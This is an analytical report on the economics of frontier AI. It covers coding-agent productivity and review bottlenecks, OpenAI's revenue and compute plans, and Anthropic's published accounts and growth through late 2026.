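The cost of running the model, A, came to less than a dollar for all the chatbot assistance Merali's translators used, but it is no longer trivial for agents that work for hours. SemiAnalysis writes that Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks. Its benchmark, which Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, therefore concentrates on fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading, where its designers expect frontier models to have the most impact. OpenAI has competed on cost. IBTimes UK reports its claim that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional assignments, at about 5% of the cost per task. The most capable model can therefore lose customers to a cheaper one on ordinary tasks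 but keep them on tasks where success is worth a lot of money.

### More code, and more code to review

Researchers can observe output directly in software development, where agents are already widely used. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. A pull request is a set of proposed changes to a program that colleagues review before merging it into the shared code. The company did not limit its engineers' use of AI coding tools, so He and colleagues regard its results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

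The company came close to its target in April 2026, the tenth month. To find out how much AI contributed, the researchers used records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 onwards. They compared each developer's monthly output before and after first using AI, and subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, then kept rising with experience. With strict controls for whatever else changed from month to month, it reached 1.5 times the earlier level. Output took roughly nine months of use to double. Developers chose when to adopt the tools and how heavily to use them, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

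Developers got more done, rather than just splitting the same work into smaller pull requests to meet the target. The added pull requests were larger than before and contained proportionally more new features and bug fixes. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

Checking was the bottleneck. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Within months of the announcement, automated review covered more of the code than human review did. In the formula's terms, the company kept V down by giving much of the checking to machines and doing the rest less thoroughly. This doesn't appear to have caused immediate damage, since developers did not reverse or repair merged changes more often. But design faults can take longer to surface, and colleagues who no longer read each other's code may come to understand it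 less well.

Other studies disagree about whether AI makes programmers faster. He and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which AI made isolated tasks 21% to 56% faster, a public-sector study that found no significant change, and a field study in which experienced open-source developers became 19% slower. Among 16,223 Microsoft engineers, output was about 40% higher in the weeks when an engineer used AI most heavily. That figure may overstate AI's effect, because people may use AI most when they have the most work to do.

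More merged code does not necessarily bring a company more money. The company still has to release a product that customers value, and waiting for code review is only one of the delays that can offset faster programming. Hong and colleagues observe that AI's economic impact seems to be growing more slowly than its benchmark scores. They suggest that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models with particular tests in mind.

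Defenders of AI's economic promise usually reply that firms need time to reorganise. Computers are a respectable precedent, which He and colleagues also cite. Heavy investment in them between the 1970s and the 1990s raised productivity only where firms also changed their workflows, trained their staff and let more people make decisions. The findings of He and colleagues partly support the reply. Most of the gain came from months of practice, and it was concentrated in newer codebases, with very little in older ones. A company that had judged the tools after a few weeks would have seen a gain of about 12%.

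But people could use this reply to excuse almost any disappointing result, at least for a while. It becomes testable if it includes a prediction that firms with longer experience will pull ahead in finished products and profits, which can't be checked by counting pull requests. It also complicates the link between capability and revenue. If customers need most of a year to learn to use a model, a developer's sales can keep growing as use of the model spreads, even if the model doesn't improve. He and colleagues could not separate the effects of the three generations of frontier model released during their study. So even with detailed records from inside one company, they could not tell how much of the gain came from better models and how much from people getting used to them.

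## OpenAI's revenue and computing power, 2019 to 2026

OpenAI started raising large sums for computing power before it had a product. It was founded in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory, and in March 2019 it set up a for-profit company, OpenAI LP, controlled by the non-profit. OpenAI (2019) said that the most dramatic AI systems used the most computing power, and that it would have to invest "billions of dollars in upcoming years" in compute, staff and supercomputers. The new company had about 100 employees and worked only on research. It hoped to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, and then work out how to earn a return. Investors in the first round could receive up to 100 times their money, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit.

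Microsoft invested $1 billion later that year. In *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*, Vanian (2019) called even this "petty cash" compared with what OpenAI would need. These early investors bet that more compute would produce more capable models, before OpenAI had any sales to indicate whether customers would pay for them.

### Revenue since the first product

In 2020, OpenAI released its first commercial product, a paid interface that let other companies' software send text to its GPT-3 model and receive a reply. It earned little, and press reports citing unnamed sources put OpenAI's total revenue for 2022 at about $28 million. In November 2022 the company released ChatGPT, a free chatbot, and within a few months it added a $20 monthly subscription and a better model, GPT-4. Friar gives a run rate of $2 billion for 2023.

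More compute can't fully explain a jump of that size. ChatGPT at first ran on a model closely related to ones developers could already pay to use through the interface, so much of its appeal came from being easy to use. GPT-4 then gave people a reason to subscribe. The subscription and GPT-4 launched within weeks of each other, and the sales figures don't separate their effects.

| Period | Amount | Measure | Basis |
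|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about $28 million | revenue | unnamed sources |
| 2023 | $2 billion | run rate | OpenAI |
| 2024 | $3.7 billion | revenue | audited accounts |
| 2024 | $6 billion | run rate | OpenAI |
| 2025 | $13.07 billion | revenue | audited accounts |
| 2025 | over $20 billion | run rate | OpenAI |
| July to September 2026 | $10 billion | revenue | unnamed source |
| End of September 2026 | close to $50 billion | run rate | OpenAI |
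| End of November 2026 | $50 billion | run rate | unnamed sources |

OpenAI is a private company and does not publish its accounts. The audited figures come from *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026). Zitron, a newsletter writer and persistent critic of the industry, saw the documents and says the Financial Times independently verified them. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributes the figure for the third quarter of 2026 to a person familiar with a call OpenAI held for investors.

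OpenAI's latest run rate was $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal outlook for the quarter, according to a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). OpenAI calculates its run rate by adding revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company declined to give details of the method.

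Such figures need checking against booked revenue where possible. In late September, *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Mills, 2026) cited unnamed sources for its figure. Friar later gave a figure of close to $50 billion for the end of that month. At $70 billion a year, or about $5.8 billion a month, September alone would have brought in well over half of the quarter's $10 billion. Friar's figure, about $4.2 billion a month, fits the quarter better. The unnamed sources may have been using a different measure.

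### Does revenue follow compute?

Friar bases her claim that revenue tracks compute on three years of data. She measures compute in gigawatts, a unit of electrical power. The last column of this table shows audited revenue instead of her run rates.

| | Capacity | Run rate | Run rate per gigawatt | Audited revenue per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | $2 billion | $10 billion | not reported |
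| 2024 | 0.6 GW | $6 billion | $10 billion | $6.2 billion |
| 2025 | about 1.9 GW | over $20 billion | about $10.5 billion | $6.9 billion |

The ratio is fairly steady on either measure of revenue. Between 2023 and 2025, the run rate rose by about 1% for each 1% increase in capacity. But any two quantities that triple each year keep a constant ratio, even if they are unrelated. Three data points give only two growth rates, too few to rule out coincidence.

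OpenAI's revenue and computing power are certainly connected, though perhaps not in the way Friar suggests. OpenAI can't answer customers' questions without compute, so it needs more capacity as sales grow. Similarly, a bakery that sells ten times as many loaves uses about ten times as much flour, but buying flour doesn't bring in customers. OpenAI also orders capacity based on forecasts, so capacity is sometimes ahead of usage and sometimes behind it, as Friar writes. A company that forecasts its sales well will end up with capacity in proportion to revenue, even if ordering more would not have increased its revenue.

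Friar writes that OpenAI "firmly" believes more compute in those years would have brought faster adoption and more revenue. This is the claim that matters for the loop, and her post offers no evidence for it beyond the matching curves. The claim is plausible for a company with unmet demand, but revenue from customers who were already waiting would not show that more compute had made the model better.

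Epoch AI's estimates of how OpenAI uses its compute make the steady ratio of revenue to compute look less meaningful. OpenAI used about half of its compute, or roughly 0.95 gigawatts, for inference (serving customers) in 2025, and less than half in 2024. If the 2024 share was 30%, for example, OpenAI used 0.18 gigawatts for inference that year and earned about $33 billion for each of those gigawatts. By 2025 that figure would have fallen to about $21 billion. The overall ratio would have stayed at around $10 billion per gigawatt only because research took a smaller share of compute.

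Final training runs took only 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024, so the training compute of its models could have grown much faster or slower than threefold without visibly changing Friar's totals. Her figures therefore can't be used to calculate the elasticity of revenue to training compute. Gigawatts measure electrical power, and newer chips do more calculations with the same power, so OpenAI's computing power must have grown faster than its gigawatts. Its revenue per calculation therefore fell.

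Autumn 2026 is more informative because revenue stopped growing. According to the Journal's sources, sales surged after OpenAI launched GPT-6 in September, then stalled largely because GPT-6.2 had a lacklustre debut. They did not blame a shortage of compute. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spending was accelerating in the second half of the year, so if revenue simply followed compute, it should have kept growing.

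A simple rule that revenue follows capability would also have failed, because customers did not spend more despite GPT-6.2 Astra's high score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Forlini quotes an early tester who "genuinely hated" parts of GPT-6.2 and preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding, and she adds that Google's new Neon model was taking market share. Customers' spending seems to depend on how well a model suits their work and what else they can buy, as well as on its benchmark scores. Two months is a short period, however, and the people who explained the slowdown to the Journal were giving their own interpretations.

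Earlier in 2026, revenue had also grown because more people were paying. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* reports that OpenAI had over 50 million consumer subscribers at the start of the year. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had about 100 million paying customers by the third quarter, though the two counts may not cover the same plans. The Straits Times credits new models, agents and "aggressive price cuts" for the third quarter's growth. Better models may have attracted many of these customers, but lower prices and the ordinary spread of a popular product would also have increased their number.

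### The accounts for 2024 and 2025

The audited accounts, as Zitron reports them, show where the money went, in billions of dollars.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 |
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 |

Cost of revenue is the cost of delivering the service, which for OpenAI is probably mostly inference. Revenue minus this cost is gross profit, which rose from $1.05 billion (28% of revenue) to $5.57 billion (43%). Research cost more than three times the gross profit in 2025. Even without research, OpenAI would have made an operating loss of about $1.7 billion because it spent so much on marketing.

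Many headlines gave a larger loss of $38.5 billion. This is the net loss attributable to OpenAI, and it reflects a charge of $41.55 billion for changes in the value of investors' convertible interests and warrants in the year OpenAI converted to a for-profit company. The charge was not money spent on chips or salaries. The operating loss of $20.92 billion already excludes it, so when Jacobs suggests in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* that the loss without the charge was closer to $8 billion, that figure can't be right for the company's operations.

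The smaller number may come from confusing the operating loss with cash burn, which is the cash a company pays out minus the cash it takes in. OpenAI burned $8 billion in 2025, according to CNBC's sources, cited in Futurism's *OpenAI Massively Cuts Spending Plan as Reality Closes in*. An operating loss can be much larger than cash burn because some costs, such as pay in shares, use no cash, and because a company may not yet have paid all its bills. At the end of 2025, OpenAI owed Microsoft $3.64 billion.

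Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI, charged it $17.2 billion for services in 2025, more than OpenAI's revenue. OpenAI recorded 62% of this as research and development and 35% as cost of revenue. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute evenly between research and inference. That estimate covers all of OpenAI's suppliers and measures compute rather than dollars, so it may not conflict with the Microsoft figures. Both show that a large part of the compute went to research and earned nothing in the year OpenAI used it.

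OpenAI's losses have grown more slowly than its revenue in 2026. PYMNTS gives an operating loss of $10.1 billion for the second quarter and $10.9 billion for the third. Between the two quarters, revenue rose by a little over $3 billion and costs rose by about $4 billion. As a share of revenue, the loss fell from 150% to 109%. Dina puts the third-quarter loss at $13.5 billion, including pay in shares.

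### Profitable models, unprofitable company

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that annual accounts can make a successful AI developer look worse than it is. In a 2025 interview with John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, he suggested treating each model as a separate business. He imagined a developer that spends $100 million training a model in 2023 and earns $200 million from it in 2024. In 2024 it also spends $1 billion on the next model, which earns $2 billion in 2025, and in 2025 it spends $10 billion on the one after that.

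| | Earned from the previous model | Spent on the next model | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | none | $0.1 billion | −$0.1 billion |
| 2024 | $0.2 billion | $1 billion | −$0.8 billion |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | −$8 billion |

Every finished model has earned twice what it cost, and yet the company's losses grow each year. Suppose the previous model cost C and earns m times its cost, while the next one costs g times as much as the previous one. The company's result for the year is then:

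mC − gC = (m − g)C

The company makes a profit only if m is greater than g. In Amodei's example, m is 2 and g is 10. If the company stopped increasing its spending, g would fall to 1 and it would become profitable immediately, as long as its model kept selling.

This is a simplified example, and its numbers are not Anthropic's actual figures. It ignores the cost of running the models and assumes that each model earns back its cost before customers stop using it. It also shows how risky the strategy is. The first two models make a combined profit of $1.1 billion, so if the $10 billion model earned only half its cost, the developer would lose more than four times that.

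Epoch AI applied this accounting to OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out in August 2025 and had a successor within months. It estimated that the model brought in more than it cost to run, but not enough to cover what OpenAI had spent on research and development in the months before the launch. Because OpenAI does not report its finances by model, Epoch AI had to decide which revenue and research spending to attribute to GPT-5.

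The audited accounts allow a rougher version of the test, using a year's research instead of a single model. OpenAI spent $7.81 billion on research and development in 2024 and made a gross profit of $5.57 billion in 2025. If the 2024 research produced the models that OpenAI sold in 2025, m was about 0.7, so the research had not paid for itself within a year. It may still do so, because some of it will also have improved later models. To recover the $19.18 billion it spent on research in 2025 from its expected 2026 revenue of $35 billion, OpenAI would need a gross margin of 55%, compared with 43% in 2025.

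The answer changes if the calculation includes only the final training run. Even if OpenAI had spent all of its 2024 research budget on compute, the final run's 9.6% share would be $0.75 billion, and the next year's gross profit was seven times that. But OpenAI needed the earlier experiments to know which final run to do, so revenue has to cover those too, including the failed ones, for the loop to pay for itself. A developer that leaves them out can report a profitable model while never recovering most of its research costs.

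### Spending plans to 2030

OpenAI's plans have changed several times in little more than a year. In late 2025, it had committed about $1.4 trillion to 30 gigawatts of capacity and had revenue of about $13 billion a year, according to Fortune (2025). The commitment works out to about $47 billion per gigawatt. At Friar's ratio, a gigawatt would take more than four and a half years to bring in that much revenue. When an investor asked chief executive Sam Altman how the company could afford it, Altman offered to find a buyer for the investor's shares, according to Futurism.

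By February 2026 OpenAI was telling investors that it aimed to spend around $600 billion on compute by 2030. In July the figure reportedly rose again, to $750 billion (Hess, 2026, *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*), and a presentation from the same month put it at $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). The presentation's total is 43% higher than February's, but it includes infrastructure, so the two may not cover exactly the same things.

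In the July plan, which the Financial Times had seen, OpenAI expected revenue of $840 billion from 2026 to 2030, according to Tom's Hardware. Besides the $856 billion for compute and infrastructure, it planned to spend $262 billion on everything else, leaving a shortfall of $278 billion for investors and lenders to cover. The May version had a larger shortfall, $305 billion. If revenue paid for all the other costs first, the remaining $578 billion in the July plan would cover 68% of the compute and infrastructure.

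Nearly all of that money has yet to arrive. Under the plan, revenue rises from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, and the final year provides 42% of the five-year total. OpenAI has to order the data centres well before then. If revenue were 20% below plan every year and spending stayed the same, the shortfall would grow by 60%, to $446 billion.

OpenAI now expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027, Dina reports. *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same forecasts, puts the burn for the first three months of 2026 at only $3.7 billion, so most of the increase came later in the year. It attributes the burn mainly to large compute contracts and hardware development. OpenAI is designing its own chip and a consumer device.

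The forecast for 2027 assumes that revenue will triple to about $105 billion. If sales stayed at November's pace, revenue would be around $50 billion and cash burn could more than double, though serving fewer customers than planned would save some money. OpenAI said it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, enough to cover one such year but not several. Raising more money has become harder. Dina reports that OpenAI has given investors extra time to join a reduced funding round of $20 billion, and that borrowing is expensive because it has no credit rating from the major agencies. It has also put off selling shares to the public until 2027, a delay that Altman attributed to concerns about AI safety, according to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026).

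OpenAI could respond to weak sales by buying less compute. Friar writes that OpenAI commits capital "in tranches against real demand signals" and negotiates flexible contracts, and the reduction in February shows that its targets can fall. But the Journal reports that OpenAI has already signed up for around $750 billion of compute by the end of the decade, equal to 88% of the spending in the July plan. OpenAI has not published the terms of those contracts, so outsiders can't tell how much it would still have to pay if sales were weak.

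## Anthropic's accounts and the sale of coding agents

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic has published its accounts, as it had to before it could sell shares on the stock market. Former OpenAI researchers founded the company in 2021. It filed a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2 and 10 November. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was seven times its revenue for all of 2025, and it had begun to earn more than it spent on compute.

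### Revenue and the cost of compute

Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023 and $386 million in 2024, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending at $433 million in 2023, more than ten times that year's revenue. The table gives later figures in billions of dollars, except in the fourth column.

| | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute cost per dollar of revenue | Operating result |
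|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.59 | 7.33 | $1.60 | −8.1 |
| January to March 2026 | 4.73 | about 3.4 | $0.72 | −1.7 |
| April to June 2026 | 11.56 | about 5.6 | $0.48 | +1.0 |
| July to September 2026 | 16.96 | 9.86 | $0.58 | −0.6 |

*Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026), a Reuters report published in The Korea Times, gives the costs for 2025. *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra, gives the quarterly revenue and the ratios used to calculate compute costs for the first two quarters. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* gives the operating results for the second and third quarters.

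In 2025, Anthropic's revenue covered less than two-thirds of its compute bill, and investors paid for the rest, along with salaries and all other costs. In the first half of 2026, compute cost 55 cents per dollar of revenue. Revenue then paid for running current models, training new ones and nearly all of the company's other costs, so Anthropic could have kept spending at that level with almost no new money from investors. To expand on the same terms, it would need revenue to keep growing as fast as its costs.

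Serving customers had also become much cheaper relative to what they paid. The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* gives a gross margin of −94% for 2024, meaning Anthropic spent $1.94 on servers for every dollar it charged. According to Tom's Hardware, serving customers took at most 27% of compute spending in the first half of 2026, which implies at most 15 cents per dollar of revenue. The two calculations may not count the same costs, but that would not explain such a large difference.

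Anthropic has also recovered its earlier spending faster than OpenAI has. OpenAI's gross profit in 2025 was about 0.7 times its research spending the year before. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion. Subtracting all costs other than compute ($15.7 billion), and 27% of the compute bill to cover serving customers ($5.1 billion), leaves $12.4 billion. That is almost as much as the $12.65 billion Anthropic spent in total in 2025, with three months of 2026 left. The true return on research is probably higher, because the costs subtracted for 2026 include researchers' salaries and the 2025 total includes the cost of serving customers.

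Anthropic blamed its operating loss in the third quarter on $5 billion of compute that it had secured through short-term commitments, at much higher prices than it pays under multi-year contracts, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*. Sacra also lists about $2 billion in charges for matching charitable donations. Without those charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, so the loss does not show that selling Claude, as Anthropic calls its models, had become unprofitable.

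### Why the net loss is so large

Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104 billion, about three times its revenue. Over 90% of the loss, $94.3 billion, was an accounting charge for changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. OpenAI's 2025 accounts include a similar charge. A convertible note is a loan that the investor can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends $100 million on a note that converts into shares worth $100 million, and the share price then triples. The note is now worth $300 million, and accounting rules require the company to add $200 million to its liabilities and record the increase as a loss.

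Anthropic can settle such a note by issuing shares instead of paying cash, which leaves the other shareholders with a smaller part of the company. As Anthropic's valuation climbed, the charge rose from $1 billion in 2023 to $5.4 billion in 2024 and $34.3 billion in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. The reported loss is therefore largest when investors are most optimistic and money is easiest to raise.

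Business Today attributes Anthropic's net loss of about $80 billion in the first half of 2026 largely to the cost of computing power, but the company's entire compute bill for those months was under $9 billion. The operating loss for the nine months was $1.3 billion, which leaves about $8.5 billion in items outside the running of the business. Operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used, whereas a year earlier they used $2 billion more than they brought in. These figures are a much better guide than the net loss to whether sales can pay for compute.

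### Coding agents

Much of the revenue comes from software development. Claude Code, the coding agent Anthropic launched in February 2025, edits a program's files, runs tests and returns its changes for review. By September it had a run rate of over $500 million, about a tenth of the company's total, according to Banker's *Anthropic достигна оценка от 183 млрд. долара след ново финансиране* (2025), a Bulgarian report. That figure leaves out revenue from coding tools that other companies build on Claude, so it understates Anthropic's earnings from programming.

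Agents can increase revenue without attracting new users because they call the model many times during one task. Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. A task that used two million input tokens and 100,000 output tokens would cost $10 before any discount for reused text, or half the price of a month's basic subscription. Usage charges made up 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

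Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late November 2025, and its revenue growth then sped up sharply. The figures below follow from the totals and growth rates in the filings.

| | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | $0.8 billion | about 110% |
| July to September 2025 | $1.4 billion | 76% |
| October to December 2025 | $2.0 billion | 47% |
| January to March 2026 | $4.7 billion | 132% |
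| April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion | 144% |
| July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | 47% |

Growth had been slowing throughout 2025, as it usually does when a company gets bigger, so an existing trend does not easily explain the acceleration. It surprised Anthropic too. The Decoder reported in November 2025 that the company planned for $15.2 billion of revenue in 2026, and Anthropic earned more than that in six months. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes a "near-consensus among insiders" in late 2025 and early 2026 that Anthropic had pulled ahead in the areas that mattered.

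More compute is a poor explanation for the surge. Epoch AI judges that Anthropic was "almost certainly well behind OpenAI" in compute in 2025. Yet Peers reports in *Anthropic's Revenue Growth Suggests OpenAI Is Overvalued* that Anthropic's revenue run rate reached $30 billion in April 2026 and appeared to pass OpenAI's. Anthropic counts all its sales through cloud partners, which makes the comparison somewhat more favorable to it. Even so, if revenue simply tracked compute, as Friar suggests it does at OpenAI, Anthropic should not have caught up so quickly with much less compute.

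Anthropic's growth came largely from large customers. In September 2025, more than 950 customers had each generated at least $100,000 in revenue over twelve months, and a year later more than 11,900 had. The later group provided $26.1 billion, or 74% of Anthropic's revenue for the twelve months, an average of about $2.2 million each. About 250 of them generated at least $10 million each.

Anthropic also reported net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that existing customers were spending roughly nine times what they had spent a year earlier. Its revenue grew about thirteenfold over twelve months. If the two measures cover the same period, existing customers provided about 69% of the latest revenue, and most of the growth came from organisations that had tried Claude and decided to use much more of it. That fits the view that better models made more work worth delegating.

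However, diffusion can also happen inside a customer. A bank may start with twenty programmers using Claude and later give it to two thousand, even if the model stays the same. Some of the spending in 2026 may also come from customers getting better at using tools they adopted in 2025, since the developers that He and colleagues studied kept getting more out of AI for months. The retention figure includes all of these effects. Separating them would require spending records for customers who kept an older model after a better one came out.

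Customers don't always choose the most capable model either, evidently because a cheaper one is good enough for many tasks. Willison (2026), a blogger on AI, reproduces an estimate of spending on Anthropic's models in July 2026 from Ramp, which has billing data on 70,000 companies. The expensive Fable 5 accounted for 8% of the spending and Opus 4.8 for 28%. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* adds that some organisations have cut back on Claude Code because of its cost.

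Anthropic may also struggle to keep some of its revenue. Its five largest customers provided about a quarter of the total in the first nine months of 2026, and many large customers have no long-term contract. Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, a legal software company, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing product, so better performance by OpenAI's models may not have been the reason. Anthropic also estimates that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms provided 5% to 7% of revenue, or up to $2.3 billion. Asianet Newsable raises the related question of how much Anthropic earns from distillation, in which other developers train their own models on Claude's answers. These developers pay for Claude's capability but use it to build models that may take Anthropic's customers.

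### The slower third quarter

Wheatley (2026) reported in *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B* that Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth had fallen to 45% in the third quarter, based on preliminary figures the company disclosed in October 2026. The November amendment raised the figure to 47%, a third of the previous quarter's rate. The slowdown was smaller in dollars, as Anthropic added $5.4 billion in quarterly revenue after adding $6.8 billion the quarter before.

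thezvi attributes the slowdown mainly to the quality of Anthropic's models relative to the competition. Users disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, Fable had problems with data retention, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. If this is right, revenue depends on relative capability, or how a developer's models compare with its rivals', and not just on absolute capability, meaning what the models can do. Anthropic's newer models could have been better than its older ones and still have earned less than expected because competitors had improved more.

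Astra can't have caused the whole slowdown, since OpenAI began releasing it only in September. But the timing within the quarter supports thezvi's argument. Anthropic's run rate rose only from $65 billion in July to $71 billion at the end of September. By then, OpenAI's run rate was nearly $50 billion, well above the $40 billion a year implied by its revenue for the whole quarter.

Businesses might use less AI in July and August because their staff are on holiday. Such a seasonal lull, which thezvi also mentions, would not be evidence about capability. But in 2025 Anthropic's revenue grew faster in the third quarter than in the fourth, the opposite of what a summer lull would produce. One earlier year does not rule out a seasonal effect, especially at a company growing this fast. Still, a general lull could hardly explain why OpenAI did so well in September.

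Limited capacity is a more serious alternative. Anthropic buys much of its compute 12 to 18 months ahead, so it ordered much of the capacity for the third quarter of 2026 during the first nine months of 2025, when its run rate was between $1 billion and roughly $5 billion. Kim argues in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that the company underestimated demand and was likely to suffer for its caution. Parekh wrote in *Anthropic's AI Compute Constraints throttling growth* that the shortage slowed sales that spring. If a shortage also held back revenue in the third quarter, customers wanted more of Claude than Anthropic could supply, and even a much better model would have earned little more until new chips arrived.

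The $5 billion of short-term compute shows that Anthropic was short of capacity and willing to pay extra for it. That sum exceeds the $4.3 billion increase in its compute bill from the second quarter to the third. But Anthropic also cut its prices, which it estimates lowered revenue by about $600 million. A company that has sold all it can produce has little reason to charge less, unless it fears losing customers to a rival or has found a cheaper way to serve them. The price cuts therefore suggest that competition mattered alongside the shortage. They directly explain little of the slowdown, because adding back the $600 million would raise revenue growth only from 47% to 52%.

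Each additional dollar spent on compute also brought in less additional revenue than before. Revenue rose by about $3.15 for each additional dollar of compute cost between the first and second quarters, but by only $1.25 between the second and third. Expensive short-term contracts and research that had not yet produced anything to sell account for some of this decline. In the third quarter, compute spending grew by 78% and revenue by 47%.

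### Absolute and relative capability

A developer's revenue is the total that customers spend on such models multiplied by the developer's share of it. Absolute capability should mostly affect the total, because people buy more when AI can do more, while relative capability should mostly affect the share. This matters for the compute feedback loop because all developers' revenues can grow if the total is growing, but one developer can gain share only if others lose it.

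Anthropic's accounts and OpenAI's reported revenue can be used to estimate roughly how much of Anthropic's growth came from a larger combined total and how much from a larger share of it. Anthropic earned 26% of the two companies' combined revenue in 2025 and about 63% in the second quarter of 2026, when combined quarterly revenue was roughly four times its 2025 average. Measured in doublings, about three-fifths of Anthropic's growth came from the larger total and two-fifths from its larger share. The companies count cloud sales differently, which exaggerates the change in share, and the calculation leaves out Google and the Chinese developers. Diffusion will also have increased the total. Even so, an explanation based only on absolute capability would miss a large part of Anthropic's growth.

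Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in late September, and thezvi expected it to revive sales. The company's run rate rose 14% in October, from $71 billion to $81 billion, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. It had risen 9% over the previous two months. OpenAI's run rate stayed at about $50 billion through October and November as GPT-6.2 disappointed users. Businesses returning from their holidays should have helped both companies, so that alone probably doesn't explain Anthropic's growth.

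OpenAI's revenue stopped growing but did not fall, so Anthropic's gain cannot all have been revenue that OpenAI lost. Relative capability seems to have affected where new spending went more than it moved existing spending between the two companies. Sacra reports that many companies use both developers' models and shift work between them after each release, which would make such changes quick and easy to reverse. But one month is weak evidence, and new computing capacity could also have contributed to the October increase.

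The recovery does not return growth to its spring rate. If the run rate keeps rising by 14% a month, fourth-quarter revenue would be about $23 billion, 37% more than in the third quarter. If sales stayed at October's level, the increase would be only 19%. Both estimates assume that the run rate is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, which fits the third-quarter total well.

### From revenue to compute contracts

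Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic's spending reached an annualised rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 90 times its 2023 spending. By the end of June, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion from investors and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, so its operations and purchases had used only about $9.4 billion more than customers had paid.

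The unspent money makes it easier for Anthropic to sign large long-term contracts. In the 10 November amendment, it disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the year to the end of September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The total due by the end of 2030 is $451.6 billion, and most of the rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

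The first year's $70.7 billion looks affordable, since it is 87% of October's run rate and Anthropic's cash and short-term investments would cover it almost twice. But the contracts then require an average of about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030. To spend no more than 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute, as it did in the third quarter, Anthropic would need about $200 billion of revenue a year, two and a half times October's run rate. It will also need more contracts to keep its compute growing fourfold a year.

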